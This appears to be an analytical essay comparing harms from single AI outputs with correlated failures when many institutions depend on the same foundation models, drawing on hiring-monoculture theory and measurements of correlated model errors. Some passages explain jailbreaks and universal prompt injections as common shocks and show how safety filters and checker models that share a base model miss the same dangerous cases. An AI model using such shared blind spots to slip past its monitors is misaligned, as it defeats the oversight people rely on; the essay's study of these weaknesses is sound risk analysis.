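# Individual harmful outputs or correlated failures from shared dependence: which AI risks dominate?

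## The two kinds of risk and what correlation changes

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm through a single answer or action, such as when a chatbot gives someone instructions for making a poison or a program produces a fake video of a politician. They can also do harm because many people and organisations depend on the same few systems, so one fault affects them all. Writers on AI risk disagree about which of these is more worrying, partly because they use the same words for different things.

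Both concerns have grown with foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models on which companies build many different products. These models are very expensive to train but cheap to run for one more customer, which is why Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, saw a strong tendency towards monopoly among the most capable ones. A provider is a company that runs a model and sells access to it. A bank, a hospital and a law firm may all buy from the same provider, sometimes through a middleman and without knowing it.

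### A wrong dose and a hundred pharmacies

Output-level harm is harm traceable to a particular thing an AI system said, made or did, regardless of who else uses the system. For example, a parent asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to give a child, the chatbot gives a dose ten times too high, and the child falls ill. The harm to the child is the same whether the chatbot has one user or a hundred million.

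Correlated failures are failures of several systems or users that occur together more often than independent failures would. For example, if a hundred pharmacies used the same AI model to flag dangerous drug combinations, and an update stopped the model from flagging one combination, all hundred could miss it in the same week. The update would be the common cause, a single fault or event that makes several systems fail. The pharmacies' reliance on the model is an example of shared dependence, which means reliance by many actors on the same model, provider, computing site or training method. Shared dependence can lead to correlated failures, but it can also last for years without any trouble.

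The two kinds overlap, since each prescription that a pharmacy wrongly clears is also an output that harms a particular patient. A useful test is whether the harm would have been just as bad if nobody else had used the system. The child would have been harmed just as badly, but the hundredth pharmacy's patients might have been harmed less, because when many pharmacies make the same error, the local hospital may run out of beds and there is no unaffected pharmacy nearby to catch the mistake.

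An error can also spread from one agent to others without becoming a correlated failure in this sense. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer that runs its supply chain with AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". Other agents then order the materials, rearrange the factory and book the lorries, and the company loses millions. The whole chain of failures starts from one output and stays inside one firm.

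In research on hiring and lending, algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers use the same algorithm or very similar ones, while polyculture means that they use different ones. The terms come from farming, where a single pathogen can ruin a region that grows one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, describe the common view that monoculture improves decisions in normal times but makes them much worse after an unexpected shock. Outcome homogenization is a narrower worry that every system will fail the same people more often than would happen by chance, as when every employer's software rejects the same applicant.

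### What exactly the users share

When two institutions run the same model, an error in it enters the work of both. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of several insurers whose calculations all contain the same mistake. Changing supplier may not help. If two vendors' services use the same underlying model, an insurer that buys from both has not spread this part of its risk. Firms often fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), which may make their errors less correlated, but nobody can assume in advance by how much. The paper proposes measuring this by holding the insurers' portfolios and the storm scenarios fixed, comparing a shared model's predictions with those of separately trained models, and repeating the comparison after each insurer has fine-tuned on its own claims.

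Two institutions may instead run different models but depend on the same provider or data centre. If the service stops, insurers that use it to read claim documents cannot process claims, and payments fall behind at several companies, even if none of the models gave a wrong answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes this single point of failure from the tendency of similarly trained agents to settle on the same strategies. A provider can also cut customers off on purpose, which Vipra and Korinek listed among the systemic dangers of foundation models. They pointed out that a provider has a motive to do this if it starts competing with its own customers.

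Shared dependence is least visible when models from different providers were trained in similar ways. Reid and colleagues consider the risk highest when all agents run the same base model, but they add that different base models often share a basic design, overlapping training data such as Common Crawl (a large collection of web pages), and similar methods of training on human feedback. Error correlation measures how often two models err on the same cases or give the same wrong answers. How high it is between supposedly different models is an empirical question.

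The distinction affects which remedies work. A second provider protects a hospital against an outage at the first, as long as the two do not rent the same data centre. It also protects against a flaw found in only one model, but it may do very little about a mistake that all current models make.

### A flaw in every copy, or one bad morning

A jailbreak is a form of words that gets around a model's safety rules. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) count a jailbreak that works on every copy of a model as a common shock, along with a bad model update and a universal prompt injection, which is planted text that models everywhere will treat as an instruction. The monograph is preliminary, and the two Federal Reserve researchers wrote it in their own name.

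These cases are less alike than the grouping suggests, because a shared flaw doesn't always harm everyone at once. A bad update affects everyone who receives it on the same day. A jailbreak causes harm only when someone uses it, and a thousand people may use it on different days for different purposes, so doctors, police and courts can deal with the harms separately. In an outage, every customer needs the fallback in the same hour, and it may not have enough capacity for them all.

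The outage may still do less total damage than a flaw that users trigger one at a time. People notice an outage within minutes, and much of the harm stops when the service returns. The flaw can persist for months because each victim sees only one odd event.

Contagion, in which one failure causes the next, differs from common-cause failure, in which the same thing hits everyone. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, follow the finance literature in distinguishing the two. Nagaraj and Lee give the standard threshold for contagion. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out, but above one it can reach a large share of the population. They also show that agents can fail together without sharing a model if each defers more to the others when conditions are bad. A shared error may therefore stay small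 or grow. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the outcome depends on how the deployments interact and which safeguards keep working.

Economists use the term "systemic risk" for failures that grow until a whole system, such as finance, stops working properly, although *A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives* notes that they have no single agreed definition. The term is easily confused with "systematic risk", which all members of an economy share and so cannot diversify away. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a shared foundation model turns systematic risk into systemic risk. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for risks tied to the capabilities and reach of powerful general-purpose models.

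### Four meanings of "dominant"

Someone who says that one kind of risk dominates may be counting harms. Counting favors harmful individual outputs, because people use these systems constantly and large shared failures are rare. But the total depends on how events are defined. An outage that stops a thousand firms can be counted as one event or as a thousand.

Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a rare disaster can have the same expected loss as a common nuisance. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the money they would lose and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this to a single AI agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", which is how much the agent can reach.

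Tail loss is the loss in the rare worst cases. One way to measure it is expected shortfall, the average loss across, for example, the worst 1 per cent of years. Bank regulators care about the tail because banks cover ordinary losses from the interest they charge, but extraordinary losses can make them fail. International capital rules for credit risk cover losses up to the 99.9 per cent point of the loss distribution.

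The remaining sense is irreversibility, which does not correspond neatly to either kind of risk. A death that follows one piece of bad advice is irreversible, while an outage that halts a thousand offices for an afternoon is mostly reversible. Claims of irreversible harm to humanity as a whole carry a heavy burden of proof. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for a credible path to a specified permanent end state, one that accounts for safeguards, surviving capacity and the chances of restoring what was lost. Neither widespread use of one model nor a frightening output provides such a path by itself.

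### The average stays put and the spread does not

If each of N users has a probability p of experiencing a failure in a given year, the expected number of failures is Np. This holds however strongly the failures are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For example, a model with 100 million users and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of seriously harming each of them will seriously harm an average of 100 people a year. If each harm adds the same amount to the total loss, correlation doesn't change the expected loss either.

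What it changes is the spread. Write σ² for the variance of one user's outcome, a measure of how far that outcome strays from its average. Write ρ for the correlation between any two users, which is 0 when their failures are unrelated and 1 when they always fail together. The variance of the average outcome across all users is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The variance of a sum of N outcomes contains N terms of size σ², one for each user, and N(N − 1) terms of size ρσ², one for each ordered pair. The average is the sum divided by N, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by N², which gives the formula. As N grows, the left-hand part shrinks towards zero, which is why insurers like to have many customers. The right-hand part stays the same because it does not contain N. Ross and colleagues, who write the formula for populations of AI trading agents, call this part a floor.

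The floor matters even when the correlation looks negligible. For a failure that either happens or does not, σ² equals p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 when p is 1 per cent. A million independent users will have about 10,000 failures a year, with a standard deviation of about 100. A correlation of only 0.01 between users' failures leaves the expected number at 10,000 but raises the standard deviation to nearly 10,000.

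Ross and colleagues also split the correlation by its source. Part of the variance is shared within a model family, part is shared by all agents because they face the same environment (the same news, for instance), and part is specific to each agent. Two agents from the same family share the first two parts, while agents from different families share only the environmental part. If the three parts are equal, the correlation is two thirds within a family and one third across families, and mixing families cannot bring it below one third.

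### A thousand institutions

If 1,000 institutions each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in any year and fail independently, about 10 fail in an average year, with a standard deviation of 3.1. In the worst 1 per cent of years, an average of about 19 fail. If instead they all depend on one system and fail whenever it does, all 1,000 fail in one year out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. The expected number of failures is 10 a year in both cases. With shared dependence, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures in a decade, so a company's clean record over that period is weak evidence that the risk is low.

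If each failure causes one unit of loss, the expected loss is 10 units a year whether the institutions fail independently or all together. Correlation raises the expected loss if failures do more damage when many happen at once. Suppose the first 50 failures in an episode cause one unit of loss each and every further failure causes 20, because by then the spare staff, substitute suppliers and repair crews are all busy. Independent institutions almost never reach 50 failures, so their expected loss stays at about 10. Under full dependence, it is 1 per cent of 50 + (950 × 20), or about 190. The shared system would have to be about 19 times safer than the separate ones to bring its expected loss down to theirs, with a yearly chance of failure near 1 in 1,900.

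Most real arrangements fall between these extremes. The table applies the same costs to some of them and keeps each institution's own chance of failure at 1 per cent a year.

| Arrangement | Chance that all 1,000 fail in one year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | practically none | 10 |
| Separate systems, with a tenth of each one's risk coming from one shared fault | 1 in 1,000 | 28 |
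| Ten independent providers, 100 institutions each | practically none | 109 |
| Two independent providers, 500 institutions each | 1 in 10,000 | 181 |
| One provider for everyone | 1 in 100 | 190 |

Moving from one provider to two makes total collapse a hundred times less likely but barely changes the expected loss, because 500 simultaneous failures are already far past the point where costs jump. The average correlation between institutions is also a poor guide to expected loss when used alone. It is about 0.1 in both the arrangement with one shared fault and the one with ten providers, yet their expected losses differ by a factor of four.

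These results depend on the invented cost curve. If failures beyond 50 cost 2 units each instead of 20, full dependence costs about 20 units a year, and the shared system need only be twice as safe. If the jump comes at 150 failures, the ten-provider arrangement drops from 109 units to about 14. The cost per failure could even fall when failures coincide, because a shared system needs one repair, while a thousand separate faults need a thousand. Anyone who claims that shared dependence dominates in expected loss should be ready to show that costs rise steeply enough when failures coincide in the setting they have in mind, such as hospitals or banks.

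### When the second check shares the fault

In the most ordinary case, correlation weakens a single safety process. Suppose a provider trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a second model to screen the answers, and each misses 1 dangerous case in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case 1 time in 10,000. If the same fault causes the misses in both models, the second misses whatever the first does, and the combined rate is again 1 in 100. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the combined rate to about 1 in 900, because the chance that both miss is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each model's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses.

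Adding more checkers does not solve the problem if they share a base model. Reid and colleagues imagine five fraud-detection agents, all fine-tuned from one base model, and a new type of fraud that relies on wording the base model consistently misclassifies. If each agent had a miss rate of 1 in 100 and their errors were independent, all five would miss a case 1 time in 10 billion. Instead, these five all miss the new fraud every time, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system with 21 portfolio-building agents that review one another's work, and warns that a common base model can turn the system's apparent diversification into "a single hidden bet". It suggests drawing the agents from several foundation models and adding conventional optimisation programs, whose results do not depend on a language model.

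So shared dependence can also raise the rate of output-level harm. For example, someone might get instructions for a poison past two filters because both have the same fault, even without an outage or herd behavior.

### The case on each side

Nagaraj and Lee make one of the strongest cases for putting shared dependence first. Societies cope with failure by spreading it, so that when one firm errs, others absorb the shock. Firms that rely on the same model can all fail at once, leaving none to absorb it. In their mathematical model, Nagaraj and Lee prove that a common shock keeps the expected shortfall above a floor that neither more agents nor redundancy can lower. Detecting a harm afterwards does not help if it is irreversible, and the proof for this case assumes that review cannot intercept the action in time. Widely used models also attract more attacks, because the reward for breaking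 a model grows with its number of users while the cost of the attack need not. Each firm considers only its own losses, so it spends too little on preventing failures that would spread to other firms. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single foundation model before such failures occur.

None of their numbers comes from a real deployment, as they state. The theorems prove that a floor exists but not how high it is, and it could be almost zero. Other work adds reasons for concern but doesn't measure the floor either. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring models, firms choose a better shared algorithm and together hire worse people. In a simulated market studied by Ross and colleagues, AI traders all acted on the same misleading commentary. Insurers fear thousands of simultaneous claims.

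The opposing case starts from the expected number of failures, Np. AI can be expected to harm as many people this year as it would if every system were different, and each of them is harmed by something a system did. Extreme losses can also occur without shared failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 independent institutions, suppose that one failure in 10,000 is a catastrophe with a loss of 100,000 units, as a single set of weapon instructions in the wrong hands might be. The expected loss rises from 10 units to about 110, and the worst event is now five times as bad as all the institutions failing at once.

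A shared system may also be safer. Schneier on Security's *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), an essay on computer networks, argued that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two managed by less expert people, and that two are too few to bring the benefits of diversity. Schneier on Security's *Software Monoculture*, a version of the same essay, adds that variety can give an attacker more ways in, because a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component. Birman and Schneider's *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) favoured combining a monoculture with automated diversity, which aims to make copies differ enough that one attack does not work on them all. For foundation models, Vipra and Korinek thought that a few large producers might take safety more seriously than many rivals in a race, but they also feared that monopoly profits would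 speed up the development of riskier models.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, extend the defence to automated decisions. They argue that an auditor can find and remove bias more easily in a single hiring algorithm than in the combined results of dozens of interacting algorithms. They also doubt that polyculture offers the independence its supporters assume, because separate algorithms learn from overlapping data and human recruiters share prejudices too. Their argument applies to settings such as hiring and lending, where the number of places to fill is roughly fixed, but not to outages or dangerous outputs.

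The best reply from this side is that lowering p reduces both kinds of risk, whereas adding a second provider would not help the parent who was given the wrong dose. Halving p cuts the expected failures from 10 to 5 and the 190 units to 95, and a fault that two checkers share then gets past them 1 time in 200.

That is correct if developers remove shared failures too, but they may not. Better training, for example, makes answers more accurate but does not prevent data centre outages. Ross and colleagues point out that more capable models may have a smaller σ² and a larger ρ, so the floor, ρσ², could move in either direction. If developers eliminated every separate failure at the institutions with one shared fault but left that fault alone, expected failures would fall from 10 a year to 1, while the expected loss would fall only from 28 units to 19.

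## Theories of many institutions using one algorithm

The harms of correlation described so far occur when something breaks. Theorists have also studied, mostly in the context of hiring, whether a shared algorithm can do harm while it works as intended. Hiring suits this question because applicants usually apply to many employers, and those employers compete for the same people.

### Two firms and a better algorithm

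Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that neither firm can see. Each firm can ask its own recruiter to rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor. The two recruiters make independent errors. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but if both firms buy its ranking, they receive the same list. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked candidate on its own list who is still available.

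Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 units. Each recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
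|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiter | 1.241 | 1.228 |
| The shared algorithm | 1.279 | 1.237 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms buy it. Each then ends up with 1.237 units, slightly less than the 1.241 it would have had if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

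The loss arises because one mistake in a shared list affects both hires. If the list ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a separate list gives the other firm a chance to notice them. In the example, the best candidate goes without a job 12.6 per cent of the time when the firms share the algorithm and 11.6 per cent when they use recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan also describe a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its top choice, it can take the runner-up or meet again the next day and draw up a new list, and under many models of error it should meet again.

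Their general proof requires two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on a ranking must be worth more on average than the one below. Second, a firm hiring second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the best candidate is then more likely to be available.

Suppose an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the recruiters and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own recruiter, because of the condition about disagreeing lists. At some higher accuracy, the firm becomes indifferent between the two. But it would do better with its recruiter if the rival also used one, because it would then face weaker competition. One more small improvement is enough to make both firms adopt the algorithm, even though both would be better off without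 it.

The proof shows that such a level of accuracy exists, but not that the loss is large. In the example above, the loss is about a third of 1 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 per cent in one case with three candidates, and in another, with three firms, a fall in the average hire's value from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, the firms gain from sharing it. Under some models of error, sharing makes no difference, and in at least one case, with 15 candidates, a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

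Larger losses are possible in principle. Kleinberg and Raghavan construct cases where some workers cost more than they produce, and the shared algorithm turns an overall gain into a loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable total, for any number of firms and sources. This bound depends on an assumption about how rankings err, without which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The bound describes a worst case, and the losses in the worked examples are much smaller.

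### The best of many scores

With many firms, the case for separate algorithms becomes much stronger. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a labour market with many applicants, many firms and too few jobs for everyone. Firms see only a score for each applicant, equal to the applicant's true value plus random noise. Under monoculture every firm sees the same score for an applicant, and under polyculture each firm sees its own. Each firm makes offers to everyone above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs settle where the jobs are exactly filled and no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches.

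Under polyculture, an applicant finds work if their highest score is above the cutoff. Although a weak applicant needs only one lucky score, luck makes little difference when there are many firms, because almost everyone gets a lucky score somewhere. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and one applicant's true value is 1 unit higher than another's. On a single score, the weaker applicant comes out ahead 24 per cent of the time. If we compare each applicant's best score from 25 independent firms, this falls to about 8 per cent, and with 1,000 firms to about 2 per cent. Peng and Garg prove that as the number of firms grows, applicants above a certain true value become almost certain to find work and those below it almost certain not to, however noisy each firm's scores are.

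This works only if very large errors are rare, as they are when errors follow a bell curve. If they are common, the highest score mostly reflects who got the largest error in their favor. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later proof by Peng and Garg that in this case polyculture ends up choosing people no better than a lottery would. The scores must also be independent, which Hedden and Raghavan doubt. They cite evidence, for example, that hiring managers generally overrate attractive candidates and underrate people who speak with a foreign accent.

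Some of what firms gain from polyculture, applicants lose. Under monoculture, anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their favourite job. Under polyculture, more of the people who find work have to settle for a firm lower on their list. For some strong applicants, a shared score therefore raises both the chance of getting their favourite job and the chance of getting no job.

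Polyculture also favors people who can afford to apply to many places. Peng and Garg cite American college admissions in 2021–22, when students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

### Kyle Behm and the purple shoelaces

Kyle Behm, a young American with bipolar disorder, is the best-known example of someone excluded by a hiring test. According to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?*, seven companies rejected Behm after he applied online for hourly jobs in 2012. Before that, he had taken time off college for mental health treatment, according to 99% Invisible's *The Age of the Algorithm*. Behm's father, a lawyer, filed discrimination charges with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which added the complaints against two of the companies, Kroger and PetSmart, to an existing investigation of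 personality tests. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil writes that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked Behm down for his condition.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, explain why repeated rejection of this kind might be wrong even if each single rejection is not. They imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. The manager is foolish, but an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. (Rejecting someone because of their race is wrong for other reasons.) But when the same rule governs a large part of the job market, rejected applicants have nowhere else to go. Losing access to work or credit altogether restricts a person's life so much that it needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that helps employers choose well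 may not be enough to justify it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studies applicants instead of employers for a similar reason: a person's employment depends on the combined decisions of many employers.

Creel and Hellman do not think breaking up a dominant vendor would be enough, because rival vendors may train on the same data and learn the same accidental patterns. They mention an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background. A hiring algorithm might similarly learn to reject graduates of one college because the few in its training data happened to be bad employees.

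One proposal is to train several models that are about equally accurate and pick one at random for each decision. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model might wrongly reject only Alice and another might wrongly reject only Juan, so each judges 999 applicants correctly. If every employer uses the same one of these models, either Alice or Juan never gets an interview. If employers pick between the models at random, both have a chance each time they apply, and the employers lose no accuracy.

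Behm's case shows how such exclusion could happen, but it can't show that he would have found work if the seven firms had used different tests. It also leaves out the people who did get those jobs. If one of the firms had hired Behm, it would presumably have turned down somebody else.

### Two rankings in six, twelve pairs in thirty-six

Hedden and Raghavan build their reply on this last point. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper that started the formal study of algorithmic monoculture.) If the number of jobs and the number of candidates are fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones. Even when firms use the same list, a candidate rejected by one can be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the best person still available when the next one hires.

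In their smallest example, candidates A, B and C apply to two firms with one job each, and Firm 1 hires before Firm 2. Every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C gets no job in the two where C is last (A, B, C and B, A, C).

If the firms use separate algorithms, each can have any of the six rankings, which makes 36 possible pairs. C misses out if Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 ranks B above C. Two of Firm 1's rankings put A first and three of Firm 2's put B above C, so this happens in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. C also misses out in the six pairs where Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 ranks A above C. The total is 12 pairs out of 36, or one in three, the same as with the shared algorithm.

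The equal odds for C depend on treating the candidates as interchangeable. In the earlier example with values of 2, 1 and 0, one person always went jobless, but that person was more likely to be the best candidate under the shared algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the two systems will probably exclude different people, but deny that this makes monoculture more likely to shut out a whole social group.

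Whether sharing one algorithm makes it more likely that a whole group is shut out of jobs depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If 100 candidates apply to 90 firms with one job each, a single algorithm might rank every member of some group in the bottom ten, which 90 separate algorithms are very unlikely to all do. This doesn't show that separate algorithms are safer, because under polyculture a candidate can miss out without being at the bottom of every list. Someone whom all 90 firms rank second will go jobless if each firm hires a different favourite. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is shut out. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one guarantees that no group is shut out, while separate algorithms could still shut one out by accident. Hedden and Raghavan think neither assumption is obviously more realistic.

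They also answer the worry that a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless every year. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B again gets no job. If the firms had shared one ranking, reversing it would have changed who missed out.

This reply is weaker than their point about the number of jobs, because it works only if rankings change. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to respond to new credentials and recent job performance. But someone no firm hires has no recent job performance, and a penalty for a chronic health condition, as in O'Neil's account of Behm, could last for years. Separate algorithms would help such a person if only some of them imposed the penalty. Someone else would then miss out, but probably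 not the same person each time.

### Pooling the scores

Hedden and Raghavan concede more to the objection that monoculture wastes information. They accept that separate algorithms perform better than one shared algorithm of similar quality. Besides the benefit that Peng and Garg describe, separate algorithms lead people to try more options. Suppose a thousand people choose in turn between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks whichever has done better so far. If the better option has bad luck early, everyone may abandon it and never discover the mistake. If they instead form several groups that do not share results, each group has its own chance of discovering which option is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, the single group is more likely to end up wrong.

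They suggest combining the firms' separate algorithms into an ensemble that every firm uses. In their simulations, 1,000 candidates had true values with a standard deviation of 1, and each score had noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ensemble that averaged all the firms' scores led to the best hires for every number of firms they tried. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did noticeably worse. The ensemble did best because every hiring decision draws on all the scores, whereas with separate algorithms each firm uses only its own.

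However, someone would have to build the ensemble. If one firm gives applicants a personality test and another looks at their social media, the ensemble needs the test results and the social media data for every applicant. Hedden and Raghavan admit that this may cost more than it is worth. They expect competition to help, since a firm that finds good applicants the shared algorithm overlooks has a reason to keep looking.

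An ensemble also works against Creel and Hellman's proposed remedy, random selection, because it averages away the disagreement between models that random selection uses. If most models underrate Juan and a few do not, the average will probably underrate him everywhere, while random selection will sometimes get him an interview. The ensemble has better information, but relying on it is still a form of shared dependence.

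### When there is no queue for the place

The argument about fixed jobs fails if every firm hires anyone who scores above a set threshold. An applicant then has several chances under polyculture but only one under monoculture, so more people find work under polyculture. Hedden and Raghavan concede this but reply that polyculture creates more jobs in this example, which nobody should expect separate algorithms to do in reality. This is a good answer for hiring. They extend it to college places and, as an approximation, to loans, since lenders have a limited amount of money. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

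Lending is the hardest of these to classify. A small lender with a fixed pot of money resembles an employer with a fixed number of jobs. A bank that can raise more money whenever it finds a sound borrower is closer to the threshold case. Suppose five such banks each wrongly reject 20 per cent of the applicants who would repay. If their errors are independent, only one in 3,125 good applicants is rejected by all five. If the banks share a model, one in five is rejected by all of them, and no other borrower gains as a result.

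But separate models also give bad borrowers more chances. If five banks each approve 10 per cent of the applicants who would default, and their errors are independent, 41 per cent of those applicants can get a loan from at least one bank, compared with 10 per cent if the banks share a model. So even without a fixed number of loans, whether polyculture is better depends on the relative costs of wrongly refusing a good borrower and lending to a bad one.

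The reply does not cover misdiagnosis at all. When a hospital's software misses a tumour, no other patient receives the correct diagnosis in its place. A second hospital may catch the mistake if its software errs independently, but not if it has the same fault. (Independent software would also raise more false alarms, for the same reason that bad borrowers find willing banks.)

Hiring has a limited number of openings, but any number of companies can end up with faulty code. If ten companies ask the same AI model to write a login page and it makes the same security mistake in each, the same attack works on all ten. Ten different models with the same error rate would produce as many faulty pages on average, but an attacker might need a different method for each page.

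In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study yes-or-no decisions like these, with no limit on how many people can get a yes. They ask how often every model in a group is wrong about the same person, which they call the conjunctive error. This is the right measure for a good borrower or a patient with a tumour, who is harmed only if every model errs. It would understate the harm from bad loans, because a single wrong approval is enough to cause it.

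If each institution trains its model on its own independent data, the conjunctive error falls quickly with the number of institutions, as in the example of the five banks. Cohen and colleagues ask whether several models trained on one shared dataset can do as well. This depends on whether the errors come from the random choices that training usually involves, since training again on the same data can remove those errors. Cohen and colleagues prove that for a class of especially stable training methods, the chance that every model is wrong about a person shrinks exponentially with the number of training runs, as long as one run is not too likely to be wrong about that person.

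If an error results from a gap in the data, retraining does little to fix it. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group, and the shared dataset has 1,000 records. There is a 37 per cent chance that the dataset contains nobody from the group. If so, every model trained on it may reject the whole group and still look very accurate overall. Reducing this chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 13,800. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data. Random selection among models, as Creel and Hellman propose, would not help these applicants, since every model in the set would reject them.

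## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

The examples so far assumed some correlation between systems' errors. Researchers have tried to measure that correlation, mostly by giving many models the same test questions and comparing their wrong answers. The results matter to anyone who buys a second model as a safeguard.

### Two good models agree because they are right

How often two models agree is, by itself, weak evidence of whether they make the same mistakes. If each answers 90 per cent of questions correctly and they err independently, both are right on 81 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 1 per cent, so they match on 82 per cent. Two independent models with 50 per cent accuracy match on only half. A comparison that ignored accuracy would therefore wrongly suggest that the errors of the more accurate pair are more closely related.

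*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by looking only at the questions that both models get wrong and measuring how often they give the same wrong answer. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that pick among the wrong options at random agree a third of the time. A higher rate means that something makes them more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

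*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative measure that uses every question. It starts from an older measure, error consistency, which takes the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected by chance, and divides by the largest possible excess over chance. But error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model is.

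Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), works with the probability that each model gives to each option. For every question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for the same option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Averaging over all questions gives the observed agreement, c_obs. For the chance agreement, c_exp, Goel and colleagues imagine two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real ones do, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. Then

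CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.7 on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. A value of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means complete agreement.

### Wrong together on two leaderboards

Kim and colleagues took the models' answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test score. HELM, a Stanford project, uses four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. The Hugging Face leaderboard, run by a company that hosts AI models, uses harder questions, most with ten options.

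| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both err | Agreement if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM gave the same answer more often than they would have by choosing wrong answers at random. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so a customer who bought both for safety would have had no warning that they made the same mistakes.

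Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models' errors more alike. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer is associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a basic architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agree more, even when their developers and architectures differ. On HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on about 14 percentage points more of their shared errors than two average models do, while having the same developer adds only 2 points. By that estimate, a buyer who picks two highly accurate models from rival companies gets more closely matched errors than one who picks two average models from a single company.

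Goel and colleagues used CAPA and found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Using Mamba instead of the usual transformer architecture did not seem to be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

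### Hard questions and tempting answers

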